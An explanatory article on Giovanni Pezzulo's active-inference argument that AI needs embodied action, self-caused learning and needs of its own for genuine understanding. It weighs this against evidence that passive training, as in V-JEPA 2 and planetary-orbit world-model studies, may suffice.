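# Giovanni Pezzulo on what AI would need for genuine understanding and agency

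## Pezzulo's claim and the theory behind it

Giovanni Pezzulo is a cognitive scientist at the National Research Council's cognitive science institute (ISTC-CNR) in Rome, Italy. His laboratory studies how people and other animals plan, make decisions and act together. With the neuroscientists Thomas Parr and Karl Friston, he wrote the standard textbook on active inference (2022), a theory that treats perceiving, acting and learning as one process. He argues that today's AI systems lack what grounds understanding in animals, because these systems learn from data that people collected, while animals learn by acting and have needs of their own.

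Five texts, all with co-authors, carry his view of AI:

- November 2021: Parr and Pezzulo (2021), in *Understanding, Explanation, and Active Inference*, simulated an agent that explains its own moves.
- February 2024: Pezzulo, Parr and colleagues, in *Generating meaning*, compared generative AI with living organisms.
- August 2025: Pezzulo, Parr and Friston (2025), in *Shared worlds, shared minds*, wrote about AI that learns in physical and social surroundings.
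- February 2026: Pezzulo and Levin (2026), in *Bootstrapping Life-Inspired Machine Intelligence*, looked to biology for design principles.
- July 2026: Pezzulo, Nuzzi and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded world models in biological organisms and future embodied AI*, wrote about brain circuits and robots.

### World models and passive training

The July 2026 text opens with a robot that hears the request "pass me the cup, but be careful as it is fragile." The request contains hardly any of the information the robot needs to obey it. The robot has to work out where the cup is and whether its arm can reach it. It also has to know that objects persist over time, how to grip this one without breaking it, what the speaker wants, and how people would react if the cup broke.

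A generative model can hold such knowledge as probabilities. It describes how hidden causes produce observations, such as how an apple produces an image on the retina. Pezzulo, D'Amato and colleagues (2023) explain in *Neural representation in active inference* that such a model runs in two directions. It can work from causes to observations to generate predictions and imagined scenes, which is how a language model produces text. It can also estimate what is out there by working back from observations to their causes. For the robot, the hidden cause might be the thickness of the china, and the observation might be the sound the cup makes.

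A world model is a generative model that includes hidden states of the environment and a rule for how those states change, both on their own and as a result of the agent's actions. With such a rule, the robot can predict before it moves that squeezing a cup hard will break it.

Passive training means learning from data that others selected. Large language models learn this way, by predicting the next word in text that people wrote. Several vision-language-action models, which are robot controllers that map images and instructions to movements, start from a pretrained language model. A stage of interaction may follow, but it is typically much shorter. A passively trained system can still act later. Ten thousand videos of people handling cups are passive data for a robot, even though they show people acting, because the robot chose none of them. Pezzulo calls the alternative a grounded world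 model, which an agent acquires through its own continuing interaction with its surroundings.

### Active inference, step by step

Active inference starts from the need to survive. A mammal has to keep its body temperature near 37°C, so its generative model assigns a low probability to readings far from 37°C. In this theory, surprise is the negative logarithm of an observation's probability, so those readings have high surprise. An animal that keeps its surprise low stays within the states in which it can live.

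The animal can change its predictions to fit what it senses, which is perception, or change the world to fit its predictions, which is action. In action, a goal becomes a kind of prediction. An animal that steadily expects a body temperature of 37°C will look for shade from the midday sun, while one that expected sunburn and dehydration would do badly.

Pezzulo and colleagues illustrate this with a simulated finger whose only property is its angle. In the first run, the finger points straight up and does not move, but the agent wrongly infers that it lies flat. Over about 100 steps, the agent's estimate comes to match the finger's real angle. In the second run, the estimate starts out correct, but the agent has a prior preference for a flat finger. The preference pulls the estimate away from the sensed angle, and the agent moves the finger to close the gap. After about 100 steps, the finger,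 estimate and preference agree. In the third run, the agent has the same preference but cannot move the finger. Its estimate settles halfway between the real angle and the preferred one, because the simulation weights the two equally. An agent of this kind ends up with a false belief when it cannot act on a preference, because the calculation treats preferences and expectations the same way.

Working out surprise exactly means summing over every possible hidden cause, which is usually too much computation. Active inference therefore uses variational free energy, a quantity that never falls below the surprise:

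F = D_KL[Q(s) || P(s)] − E_Q[ln P(o|s)]

Here o is the observation and s is the hidden state, such as whether the cup is fragile. P(s) is the probability the model assigns to each state before the observation, P(o|s) is the probability of the observation given each state, and Q(s) is the agent's present belief about the state. D_KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. E_Q is the average over states, weighted by Q(s), and ln is the natural logarithm. The first term grows as the agent's belief moves away from P(s). The second grows as the belief accounts less well for the observation.

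Suppose a cup is equally likely to be fragile or sturdy, and tapping it gives the right answer 90% of the time. The agent taps and hears the sound of a fragile cup. If its belief stays at 50-50, F is 1.74 bits (using logarithms to base 2, which only changes the unit). If it becomes certain that the cup is fragile, F is 1.15 bits. F is lowest, at 1 bit, when the agent is 90% confident that the cup is fragile, which is the answer Bayes' rule gives. This minimum equals the surprise of hearing that sound, which had a probability of one half.

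F scores beliefs about observations that the agent already has. To choose between plans it needs a score for observations that have not happened yet. This is expected free energy:

G(π) = −E[D_KL(Q(s|o,π) || Q(s|π))] − E[ln P(o|C)]

The symbol π stands for a plan, a sequence of actions. Q(s|π) is the agent's forecast of the hidden states if it follows the plan, and Q(s|o,π) is what it would believe about them after also making observation o. P(o|C) is the probability of that observation under the agent's preferences, C. E averages over the observations that the plan is likely to bring. The first term is the information the agent expects to gain, or epistemic value, and the second is how well the likely outcomes match its preferences, or pragmatic value. Both carry a minus sign, so a lower score is better. Parr and Pezzulo write the same quantity as the gap between expected and preferred outcomes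 plus the average ambiguity of the observations.

Now suppose the agent can either tap the cup or lift it at once, and that lifting feels the same whichever kind of cup it is. The agent's uncertainty is 1 bit before a tap and 0.47 bits after it, whatever the sound, so tapping is worth about 0.53 bits of information and lifting is worth none. If the agent has no preference between the outcomes, the second term of G is equal for both plans, so tapping has the lower score and the agent taps first. A second tap would be worth only about 0.21 bits. The agent stops testing and lifts once its preference for a delivered cup outweighs this shrinking gain.

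The calculation is the same however the agent got the figure of 90%. A robot that took it from a potter's manual would score the two plans identically and would also tap first. The calculation therefore shows why an agent should act to find things out, but not whether it must have learned its model by acting. Pezzulo's claim about AI concerns the learning, so it needs a further argument. The example suggests one, because the manual's figure holds for a potter's knuckle and ear, and a robot with rubber fingertips may be much less accurate. To find that out, the robot would have to tap some cups itself or use the records of a robot built the same way.

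### The argument of *Generating meaning*

Pezzulo made that further argument in the journal *Trends in Cognitive Sciences* with Parr, Friston, the neuroscientist Paul Cisek and the philosopher Andy Clark. They begin by noting that, on the active inference view, brains and generative AI both run on generative models. The two differ in how they acquire their models and what they use them for.

An organism uses its model to control the interactions with the world that keep it alive. The model therefore has to predict what the organism will sense when it moves, and help bring about the right sensations. This ties the model to a body and a place. The organism can also test the model by intervening and seeing whether the predicted result follows. A language model in pretraining, by contrast, predicts the next word of a text that someone has already finished, and its guess has no effect on what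 comes next in that text. Pezzulo and his coauthors hold that constant testing through action provides a foundation "essential to the development of genuine understanding."

A simulation in the 2023 paper by Pezzulo and colleagues illustrates a model built around action. A simulated rodent sweeps a whisker back and forth and predicts a touch at the end of each sweep. The next sweep is wider if no touch comes and narrower if a touch comes unexpectedly. After a few cycles, the width of the sweep matches the distance to the object, although the model has no variable for distance or objects. An observer can infer the distance from the model, but the model itself encodes a relation between movement and touch.

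According to the highlights of *Generating meaning*, reprinted in MindBlog's *Comparing how generative AI and living organisms generate meaning suggests future direction* (2024), purposive interaction also gives organisms "a core understanding and a sense of mattering," and their later knowledge builds on both. For example, a thirsty animal both predicts water and needs it.

The proposal for AI follows the same order. Future systems might learn affordances, the possibilities for action that things offer (a handle affords grasping), through embodied interaction with the world. This learning would come before passive training or replace it. Replacing passive training would mean giving up the enormous body of human text that made language models work, which a robot could still use if it handled cups first and read about them afterwards.

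The claim depends mostly on the word "essential", which the article, an opinion piece, supports by comparing organisms with machines. The 2023 paper states its premise more openly. It reaches the same verdict on generative AI after "assuming that 'meaning' and 'understanding' are inherently connected to agentive action." The verdict follows almost directly from that assumption, because systems that never acted on their surroundings would lack the grounding that understanding requires. Anyone who rejects the assumption will want to see something that passively trained systems cannot do, and Pezzulo himself had become less sure by July 2026 that such action is necessary. Clark has also co-written a paper that takes a milder position. *Active inference goes to school* (2024) does not rule out that disembodied language models could achieve understanding in some sense, but it holds that any such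 understanding would still be grounded in the bodily and social experience of the people who wrote the text.

### What "understanding" means in these texts

Pezzulo and his colleagues use the word "understanding" for several abilities. In 2025, they asked whether an AI can learn how to make a chair from a book about carpentry, whether AI systems form consistent internal maps of the world or only appear to, whether they can discover new knowledge, and whether they grasp the consequences of what they do. A system could pass one of these tests and fail another, so a single verdict on whether it understands would hide those differences.

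Parr and Pezzulo give the most exact definition, which covers only a machine's understanding of its own behavior. The machine must be able to infer why it acted as it did and communicate that inference when asked. They treat the inference as ordinary hypothesis testing. Each candidate reason predicts a different course of action, and the machine looks for the reason that best fits what it did. Active inference supplies three kinds of reason. A person goes to a restaurant because they are hungry (preference), reads the menu because they are uncertain (curiosity), and is inclined to order the same meal again because of past visits (habit).

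To show that such a machine is possible, Parr and Pezzulo simulated an agent in a T-shaped maze. A reward lies in the left or the right arm, and a cue in the remaining arm shows which side it is on. The agent cannot leave the left or right arm after entering it, so it misses the reward if it guesses wrong. The agent's generative model has two levels. The fast level tracks the agent's location, the side of the reward and the words the agent hears or speaks. The slow level tracks the stage of the task (solving the maze, hearing a question, answering it) and retains the two moves the agent made.

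The agent went to the cue, learned that the reward was on the right, and collected it. Asked about its first move, it answered that it had not known where the reward was and had explored by going to the cue. Asked about its second move, it answered that it had known where the reward was and had gone to the right arm to find it. Both answers match the beliefs the simulation recorded at the time of each move. During the question and the answer, the agent's estimate of its location also retraced its earlier route, although the agent was at the center of the maze. Parr and Pezzulo had not designed the model to produce this replay, which is similar to replay that neuroscientists have recorded in the hippocampus of rodents.

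They then asked an agent that had never entered the maze to explain itself. It first said that it had not known where the reward was but had gone straight to it on the left, which made no sense. The agent then took its own words as evidence about what it had done, and gave a second answer that was consistent but equally fictitious, saying that it had guessed, and guessed wrong. Parr and Pezzulo conclude that explaining oneself is always a kind of confabulation, which evidence constrains to varying degrees. They also note that their agent had no way to answer "I don't know," and that adding one would not be simple.

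The second experiment showed that a coherent account of an action doesn't prove the action took place, which matters when judging machines by their explanations. The agent gave good answers when its slow level carried forward a record of its own moves, but invented them without that record. A chatbot that explains itself fluently would meet the 2021 definition only if its explanation drew on similar evidence of what it had done.

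Parr and Pezzulo say their agent meets the criteria for a simple form of understanding, but they leave open whether it "really understands anything." It would fall short of the standard in *Generating meaning*. Its designers wrote the maze, the possible reasons and the preference for reward into its model, so it learned none of these by acting, and nothing happens to it if it goes without the reward.

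## What a machine would need: action, a self and needs of its own

Pezzulo's texts from 2026 describe what a machine would need to acquire its knowledge and goals for itself. It would learn what its own actions do, decide what to explore, and tell the effects of its movements from other events. It would have internal needs that made outcomes good or bad for it, and it would learn about the world before learning to talk. In July 2026, Pezzulo and his coauthors based these abilities on neural circuits in animals. They suggest the abilities as a direction for AI developers to explore, since nobody yet knows which features of brains are essential to intelligence and which are accidents of evolution.

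### Learning what one's own actions do

An animal perceives a branch partly as something to climb or grasp. These possibilities for action, called affordances, depend on the body as well as the object, because a branch that holds a small monkey may break under a large one. In the primate brain, the dorsal visual stream, which guides movement, prepares several possible actions at once. The ventral stream, which recognizes objects, and the frontal cortex help to select one. Each action then changes what the animal can do next. A monkey may walk out along a branch to bring fruit within reach, which requires it to predict what it will be able to do from there.

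Acting can also uncover facts that watching hides. Suppose that half of all cups are fragile and that the learner cannot see which. The people who demonstrate the task can tell, and they grip fragile cups gently and sturdy ones roughly. The chance of a breakage depends on both the cup and the grip:

| | Gentle grip | Rough grip |
|---|---|---|
| Fragile cup | 5% | 65% |
| Sturdy cup | 1% | 5% |
| Breakage the observer sees | 5% | 5% |
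| Breakage a learner finds by gripping at random | 3% | 35% |

The observer sees gentle grips only on fragile cups and rough grips only on sturdy ones. Each grip breaks 5% of the cups, so the grip seems to make no difference. If the observer then gripped unfamiliar cups roughly, it would break more than a third of them. A learner that picks its grip at random tries each grip on both kinds of cup, so it discovers that the grip matters. However, it breaks 19% of its cups while practicing, compared with 5% for the demonstrators.

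This kind of intervention is central to Pezzulo and colleagues' argument in *Generating meaning*. The random grips are informative because they do not depend on how fragile the cup is, so a record of someone else's random grips would contain the same figures.

A model that an agent learns by acting can leave out details of the world. Pezzulo and Levin give the example of a bacterium, which finds food just by swimming straight ahead or tumbling into a new random direction, and tumbling more often when conditions get worse. Similarly, a robot would need to know how hard it can grip a cup, but not the chemistry of porcelain. They recommend letting machines direct their own exploration, with more emphasis on strategies for learning than on fixed solutions.

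### Choosing what to learn

A robot that chooses its grips at random wastes cups. If it has already gripped a hundred cups gently, it would learn little from another gentle grip but a good deal from its first rough one. If the robot treats the breakage rates as hidden states, the information term in expected free energy favors the rough grip.

Pezzulo and his coauthors wrote in July 2026 that animals have a "meta" world model, which estimates how much there is to learn from their surroundings. The brain's noradrenaline system helps adjust behavior to that estimate. When exploration is likely to be informative, arousal rises, the senses respond more strongly and the animal learns faster. Learned helplessness, in which an animal stops exploring, is the opposite extreme.

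Uncertainty alone would be a poor guide, because a robot that sought out whatever it could not predict might watch television static forever. Once the robot has learned that static is random, watching more of it would not improve the robot's model, so the expected information gain is zero.

According to the July 2026 text, generative AI would need to explicitly estimate its own uncertainty and the gaps in its knowledge, both to seek informative experiences and to judge how far to trust its predictions. In February 2026, Pezzulo and Levin wrote that most machine learning systems passively take in large amounts of data. In their revised version of October 2026, they add that this is changing through methods such as active learning, in which a system selects its own training examples, and self-play, in which it practices against itself. They still point out that researchers select the data,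 define the tasks and often shape the rewards.

### Telling self-caused events from the rest

A body can receive the same sensation when it hits something as when something hits it. Crapse and Sommer, in *Corollary discharge across the animal kingdom*, describe how nervous systems tell the two apart. A copy of the motor command, called an efference copy, goes to sensory areas, which use it to predict and discount the sensations that the movement will cause. The distinction also matters for learning. If a cup breaks as a robot closes its hand, the robot should change its estimate of how hard to grip only if the grip broke the cup, not if somebody knocked the table.

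Brucklacher, Pezzulo and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to segment self-generated from externally caused optic flow*, built a neural network that learns to make this distinction in vision. Turning the head left makes the whole image slide right, which neuroscientists call optic flow. One stream of the network runs from motor to visual areas and learns to predict the flow that each movement causes. The network treats any flow this stream fails to predict as externally caused, as Brucklacher (2023) explained in an earlier outline of the model. If a head turn should move the image by 10 degrees per second and one patch moves by 14, the remaining 4 must come from a moving object, such as a rolling cup. A second stream learns a model of these external causes. The network learned to separate moving objects from the background, which helped it categorize them.

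Brains also dampen their response to sensations they cause themselves, which is why people cannot tickle themselves. Idei, Ohata and colleagues (2021), in *Emergence of sensory attenuation based upon the free-energy principle*, asked whether this ability has to be inborn. They trained a simulated network on sensations from its own movements and from outside events. It learned to switch between dampening and amplifying its responses as the source changed.

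Experiments with mice suggest that real brains also learn part of this, and that they can do so only when what the animal sees changes with how it moves. For *Visuomotor coupling shapes a sensorimotor circuit in mouse Cortex* (2017), researchers raised mice in virtual reality, where the scene moved in step with some of the mice and at random for the others. Neurons in the visual cortex respond when the scene stops matching the animal's movement, and how strongly they responded depended on how the mouse had been raised. *Effects of Matched and Mismatched Visual Flow and Gait Speeds* describes a similar pattern in human infants. Those with at least three weeks of crawling experience respond to optic flow much as older children and adults do, unlike infants who have not crawled. The mouse study is better evidence because the experimenters decided how each mouse was raised, whereas infants who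 crawl may also be more mature in other ways.

Neuroscientists disagree about what these neurons do. According to *Feature selectivity can explain mismatch signals in mouse visual cortex*, many of them respond to a sudden stop in the flow even when the mouse is only watching. By the usual criterion, 13% of the neurons in that experiment would count as mismatch detectors, but their preferences for certain orientations and for slow or static images explained their responses better. If so, the neurons could respond this way without the brain comparing what it sees with what it predicted from its own movement. That explanation would still have to account for the effect of upbringing in the 2017 experiment.

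### Having something at stake

A broken cup is bad for the robot's owner, but not for the robot. Outcomes are good or bad for an animal because they affect its body. The brain estimates the body's state through interoception. Hunger, for example, is an inference that explains signals from inside the body. The brain also regulates that state, by means ranging from sweating to buying an umbrella. It corrects deviations after they occur (homeostasis) and anticipates future ones (allostasis).

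In July 2026, Pezzulo and his coauthors described this system as a core source of value, because its signals of success and failure come from the organism itself, not from a reward function that someone else supplies. They suggest that emotions such as joy and sadness may also be inferences about the body, and that motivation may come from changes in the body's state over time.

A machine could have a simple version of this system. Take a robot that prefers a battery level of 80, with a standard deviation of 10. If its preference follows a normal distribution, its surprise at any level, leaving out a constant, is

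(level − 80)² / 200

When the robot's charge level is 50, the surprise is 4.5. Adding 20 points of charge cuts it to 0.5, so charging is good for the robot. At a level of 78, the surprise is only 0.02, and adding 20 points raises it to 1.62. The value of charging depends on the robot's condition, just as the value of water depends on thirst. If every point of charge earned a fixed reward, charging would be worth as much to the robot at 78 as at 50.

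The robot can also plan ahead. Suppose its charge is at 80 and it has to make a delivery that uses 40 points. If it leaves at once, it returns at 40 with a surprise of 8. If it charges to 100 first, its surprise is 2 before the trip and 2 after it. A purely homeostatic robot would not charge at 80, but an allostatic one would, because a small deviation now prevents a large one later.

Pezzulo and Levin point out that an organism also has to keep its vital goals from changing as it learns. A robot that had spent a month at a level of 30 should learn that low levels are common, but not come to prefer them. Brains therefore keep such goals fixed even when the evidence would change an ordinary belief. People can still put other goals above survival, for example when they risk their lives for a commitment.

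### World models before language

Children have usually broken a few things before they learn the word "fragile." Robot controllers that start from a language model learn in the opposite order. The model learns from text first, and developers then attach images and movements to what it has learned. In the July 2026 text, Pezzulo and his coauthors argue that the biological order leaves no gap between words and the world to close later, because each word attaches to something the child already knows how to handle.

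The order would matter even more if abstract thought depended on circuits for movement. The hippocampus and the neighboring entorhinal cortex help animals navigate. Grid cells in the entorhinal cortex fire at regularly spaced locations as an animal moves. Researchers have found similar activity in people who were learning about smells of different strengths or about other people's social attributes. One proposal is that we think by reusing the brain's circuits for moving through space to move between ideas. The findings fit that proposal, but they do not show that a mind has to move through space before it can think abstractly, because the circuit might be a general one that serves both purposes.

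Pezzulo and his coauthors acknowledge practical drawbacks to the biological order. Neuroscience does not yet offer a method precise enough to guide engineers. The techniques that make generative AI efficient, such as training on large batches of data in parallel, may not suit a robot that learns from one continuous stream of experience. Text is also easier to collect and process than experience through a body.

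### How these abilities add up to agency

In an animal, these abilities support one another. In the robot, the need for charge would make some facts more worth learning than others. The robot would find those facts by exploring, and use the efference copy to tell which changes it had caused. Pezzulo and Levin call the result autonomy and describe it as a minimal self that persists over time, maintains its own goals, builds its own model, learns by itself and sets new goals.

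Such a self needs a boundary, which they formalize as a Markov blanket. For the robot, the thickness of the cup is an external state, and the robot's estimate of that thickness is an internal state. Between them lie sensory states, such as the readings of its camera and touch sensors, and active states, such as its motor commands. The sensory and active states together form the blanket. Given the blanket, the internal and external states are statistically independent:

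P(internal, external | blanket) = P(internal | blanket) × P(external | blanket)

Someone who knew all the sensor readings and motor commands would therefore learn nothing more about the robot's estimate by examining the cup. Blankets can also nest. For example, an animal has a boundary, and so does each of the cells that make it up.

A boundary of this kind does not make something an agent. In *The Problem of Meaning*, Kiverstein, Kirchhoff and Froese (2022) note that two pendulums on the same beam come to swing together, and that the mathematics of free energy can describe each as inferring the other's motion. They call this "mere" active inference. In "adaptive" active inference, a system selects its actions by the free energy it expects from them, which a pendulum cannot do. In the October 2026 version of their paper, Pezzulo and Levin also acknowledge criticism of Markov blankets, especially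 nested ones, as a description of living things.

They nevertheless hold that autonomy is "fundamental, not optional," and in October 2026 they added that developers cannot easily build it in later. The argument is strong for organisms. An organism that could not keep itself alive would not exist, so all its other abilities depend on its autonomy. In the October version, they accept that autonomy is not necessarily a precondition for artificial systems. A machine can exist without it because people build the machine and supply its power. This leaves the more modest claim that autonomy could help machines find new problems and pursue new goals. Pezzulo and Levin propose measuring autonomy by degrees, partly by testing whether a system generates its own goals or takes them from others.

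### Whether a machine's goals can be its own

The battery robot would do badly on that test, because an engineer chose its preferred level. A reinforcement learning developer could even negate the same formula and use it as a reward. Kiverstein and colleagues ask what it would take for a machine to be the source of its own needs. They start from enactivism, the view that minds grow out of the way living things maintain themselves. In a living thing, each process depends on others to keep running. A living thing also acts to stay away from the limits of what it can survive. Events matter to it because they help or threaten the processes that keep it alive.

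The robot has a small loop of this kind, since it must drive to reach its charger and charge to drive. But the loop does not make or repair the motors, the chips or the charger. Machines that produce themselves are hard to build, so Kiverstein and colleagues turn to habits. A habit such as drinking coffee every morning sustains itself, because it persists through repetition and fades without it. A robot with such habits would value whatever let it continue them. It would have needs without a metabolism, though these would not necessarily be useful, since some habits, such as smoking, are harmful.

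They suggest that active inference could provide the mathematics for such a robot. Their example is a simulated bacterium by Tschantz and colleagues, which learns what happens when it tumbles and keeps tumbling until it expects to do better by swimming ahead. They interpret a fall in free energy as a sign that the agent is doing well and a rise as a sign that it is doing badly. The agent adjusts its behavior accordingly, which they consider a minimal form of agency.

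Other researchers doubt that this mathematics can describe an agent. Di Paolo and colleagues object that it describes systems that keep returning to the same set of states, so their past has no lasting effect on them, whereas organisms go through lasting changes, such as metamorphosis or learning a skill. Kiverstein and colleagues reply that an agent has to keep reorganizing itself to balance exploration against its preferences, so its behavior depends on its history. They admit that nobody has yet built the formal models to show this.

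Another objection comes from Aguilera and colleagues, who calculated that, for a class of simple systems, the mathematics holds only if the agent and its environment influence each other symmetrically, while a real agent regulates its side of the exchange. Kiverstein and colleagues answer that every model idealizes, and that a system can violate the assumption for a while and still fit the model on average. But the violations would occur when the agent takes control of the exchange, which is the behavior the model was supposed to explain.

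Even a perfect model of autonomy might not be autonomous. The simulated bacterium exchanges no matter or energy with its surroundings, and it does not produce itself. Froese, who co-wrote *The Problem of Meaning*, had already argued, with a different co-author, that unlike a simulated agent, an organism exists because of what it does. On that view, the agent only behaves as if it had goals of its own. Kiverstein and colleagues leave both objections as questions for further research.

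Evolution set a mammal's preferred temperature of 37°C, so the robot's goal can't be ruled out merely because it also came from outside. A better test is what happens when the goal goes unmet. A mammal that overheats will die, whatever temperature it prefers. If an engineer deletes the robot's preferred level, the robot is unharmed until its battery runs out, and then it stops. The battery is therefore closer to a need than the preferred level of 80 is, although anyone can recharge the robot and nobody can revive the mammal. Two robots with the same model and the same preferred level would act identically, even if running out of charge destroyed one and only paused the other. A developer who wants a robot that charges on time needs only the preferred level, but real needs would bear on whether anything matters to the robot.

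## The case that passive training is enough

A developer who wants a robot to handle cups safely could argue that the robot never needs to break one itself, because people have already filmed and written about such accidents. If the robot can learn from those records, practicing on its own would be a slow and expensive way to learn what people already know.

Several groups of AI researchers work from this assumption. *V-JEPA 2*, a paper from Meta (Assran, Bardes and colleagues, 2025), describes the challenge as learning to understand the world and act in it "largely by observation." *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2023) argues that passive data can contain the results of actions. A reader can learn from an experiment someone else ran, and the internet is full of reports of what people tried, what happened and why.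 This partly answers the grip example. The observer there went wrong because every demonstrator gripped fragile cups gently, but a large enough collection of videos would also include careless people.

Different ways of learning may also lead to the same internal model when they are applied to the same world. A robot that drives around a kitchen and a model that only watches videos of it both have to predict what will appear around the corner. Both may learn a map of the kitchen, because a map is a compact way to make those predictions. Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *The Observer Effect in World Models*, hold that a broad understanding of physics can emerge from large and diverse data without special design.

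### How far Pezzulo agrees

Pezzulo has moved toward this position. In *Generating meaning* (2024), he and his coauthors called testing through action essential to genuine understanding. In August 2025, Pezzulo and colleagues allowed that agency might be unnecessary if the data were large and varied enough to cover every situation that matters. They also accepted that for many purposes a robot that worked would be enough, whether or not its inner workings counted as understanding. By July 2026, Pezzulo and colleagues considered it unclear whether passive training would ever reach fundamental limits, partly because AI methods were changing so fast. They thought active and passive learners might form similar models of some domains, such as space.

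These later statements do not quite contradict the first, because the subject in 2024 was what genuine understanding requires and in 2026 it was what an intelligent machine requires. Someone could accept both by saying that a passively trained robot might do everything people ask of it and still understand nothing. But then knowing whether a robot understands would not help us predict what it can do. The weaker claim, that passive training may limit a machine's abilities, is more useful because experiments can test it.

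Pezzulo and his coauthors also argue that the success of language models doesn't show that passive training is the better way to learn. AI research advances fastest where it suits the available chips and software, and text suits them very well, so passive training may be ahead because it fits today's computers.

### Who chose the data

Bermejo, Hüg and Di Paolo (2020) describe the best-known experiment on this question in *Rediscovering Richard Held*. In 1963, Richard Held and Alan Hein raised kittens in the dark and put them in a lighted carousel in pairs, for three hours a day over eight weeks. One kitten in each pair walked freely, and its movements pulled along the other, which could not walk, so both saw much the same things. Held and Hein then tested the kittens on a visual cliff, which has a shallow side and an apparent drop. The active kittens distinguished the two sides, and the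 passive ones showed no sign of doing so.

Hein and Held later let kittens use one eye while walking and the other while being carried. The same kittens passed the cliff test with the first eye and failed it with the second, so the passive kittens had not failed simply because they were timid. Held's team found a similar effect in people whose prism glasses shifted their view to one side. People who walked adapted to the glasses, but people in a wheelchair did not, even when they controlled the chair themselves. Adapting seems to have required the familiar link between walking movements and changes in what they saw.

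Other laboratories had trouble repeating these results. Some found no difference between active and passive movement, and some found that people adapted without moving at all. One group that repeated the kitten experiment suspected that the passive kittens had just been bored, so they gave some kittens toy cars to watch and let others drive their own cart by lifting their heads. Kittens that paid more attention could judge depth even though they had not walked. The kittens that drove a cart were not entirely passive, and Bermejo and colleagues conclude that activity comes in degrees, depending on who starts a movement, controls it and monitors it.

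*Where Is the Action in Perception?* reports another objection, that the passive kittens may have seen normally but not learned to connect what they saw with how to move their legs. The cliff test measures a kitten's behavior, which is only indirect evidence of what it sees.

The passive kittens also lacked the motor commands that produced the images they saw, whereas a robot's log can contain both. If two identical robots run the same learning program, and one learns from the other's complete log in the same order, they will end up with the same model, whichever of them moved. For machines like these, choosing the data can matter only by changing what the log contains. A robot that chooses its data can look for what it does not know and correct its own mistakes. If it drops cups because its left finger slips, another robot's log may contain nothing about that problem.

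Lampinen and colleagues tested how much a machine can learn from someone else's experiments. They simulated systems of five variables, A to E, with new causal links in every round. An expert program first changed each variable to see what it affected, then used the results to make one variable as large as possible. A neural network learned only by imitating records of the expert. In those records, D never influenced E, even indirectly. The researchers then let the network act in systems where D was the main influence on E. It experimented, discovered the link and used it, earning close to the highest possible reward. Its choices matched the expert's better than they matched any of four simpler rules, two of which relied on correlations.

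They also tested Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters that had learned only by predicting text. The model had to find out by experiment whether color, shape or texture earned a reward. The four worked examples in its prompt covered only two of these features. It could still solve the task when the third feature was the one rewarded, but only if the examples included explanations or reasoning.

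These results show that a system can learn how to experiment without experimenting during training. It still had to act at test time to discover the new links, and its training data came from an expert that had acted. Lampinen and colleagues add that their systems were small and that active learning can be much more effective. Since that study, language models have become capable agents, but developers also train them by reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from the results of its own attempts. The models' success as agents therefore cannot show what passive training achieves by itself.

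A robot version of the carousel would be a better test. One robot would choose its own experiences, while another would learn from data that people selected, including camera images, motor commands and touch. Both would then handle unfamiliar objects. If the second robot caught up once it had enough varied data, choosing would only save time. If it stayed behind however much data people added, the choice itself would matter, as Pezzulo suspects.

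### Prediction and world models

Meta's V-JEPA 2 is a good test of whether passive data can produce a world model that a robot can use. Assran and colleagues first trained it on more than a million hours of internet video. They hid parts of each clip, and the model learned to predict a compressed description of the missing parts rather than every pixel. It could therefore ignore details such as the exact position of each leaf on a tree.

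Video alone did not teach the model what a robot's commands do, so Assran and colleagues kept the trained model fixed and added a second network, which learned to predict how the scene would change after each movement of a robot arm. This took less than 62 hours of recordings, including failed attempts. Human operators had steered the arm in all of them, so this stage was passive too.

To carry out a task, the robot receives a picture of the goal. It imagines the results of hundreds of possible movements, looks for the one that would bring the scene closest to the picture, makes that movement and plans again. Assran and colleagues tried it on arms in two laboratories that did not appear in the training data, with ten attempts at each task in each laboratory. They compared it with Octo, a vision-language-action model that other researchers had trained on more than a million robot recordings.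 Average success rates were:

| Task | V-JEPA 2 | Octo |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 65% | 15% |
| Grasp a box | 25% | 0% |
| Pick up a cup and place it | 80% | 15% |
| Pick up a box and place it | 65% | 10% |

A robot can therefore plan with a world model that it did not acquire through its own actions. But for the pick-and-place tasks, people also supplied pictures of two intermediate steps, and they tried several camera positions before finding one that worked. The model's predictions became less accurate the further ahead they went, and none of the tasks required knowing that a cup can break. The method beat Octo, but Octo had also learned passively, so the result doesn't show how either compares with a robot that learned by acting.

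A model can also predict well without learning the laws behind what it predicts. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a model on ten million simulated sequences of planets orbiting a sun. It predicted their positions almost perfectly, with an R² above 0.9999 (R² measures how well predictions fit the data, and 1 is a perfect fit). The researchers then trained it a little further to predict the force on each planet. According to Newton, that force depends on the two masses and the distance between them:

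F ∝ m₁m₂ / r²

The model predicted forces poorly. When the researchers searched for the formula that best described its predictions, they found a different false law in each of five samples of solar systems. Three of these laws left out distance.

A similar thing happened with the board game Othello. Models trained on lists of moves almost always proposed legal ones. When Vafa and colleagues trained such models to reconstruct the board, they often put pieces in the wrong places, but the reconstructed board frequently allowed the same legal moves as the real one. The models had learned only enough about the board to predict the next move. In the same way, a model trained on videos of careful people could predict them well without learning what fragile means, because nothing in the videos breaks.

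Internò and colleagues argue that the test was at fault. They repeated the planet experiment but left the trained model unchanged, and fitted a linear formula to its internal activity to estimate the force. In conditions outside the training range, the formula's estimates had a correlation of 0.91 with the true force, compared with 0.45 for a formula fitted to the raw inputs, so much of the accuracy came from the model's processing. After the extra training that Vafa and colleagues used, the correlation between the model's own answers and the true force was 0.05. The examples in that extra training all had a sun of the same mass, and the model lost much of its information about speed and distance as it adapted to them.

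However, a model may contain information that it does not use. Vafa and colleagues had already raised this problem with reading a model's internal activity, so they tested how the model learned a new task. Together, the two studies suggest that the model contained a fair approximation of the force but did not use it when learning something new. That would be a serious weakness in a robot that has to keep adapting. Meta's researchers avoided one source of damage by keeping their video system fixed while the robot learned about movements.

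Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, found that a model trained on passive data could learn Newton's forces if its design was changed. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, so their model had to learn which bins lay next to each other. Liu and colleagues used continuous coordinates instead. They also added noise to the positions in training, so that the model would learn to recover from small errors, and limited its input to the two latest positions, which are enough to work out a planet's velocity. They could then read the force from the model's internal activity with an R² of about 0.999.

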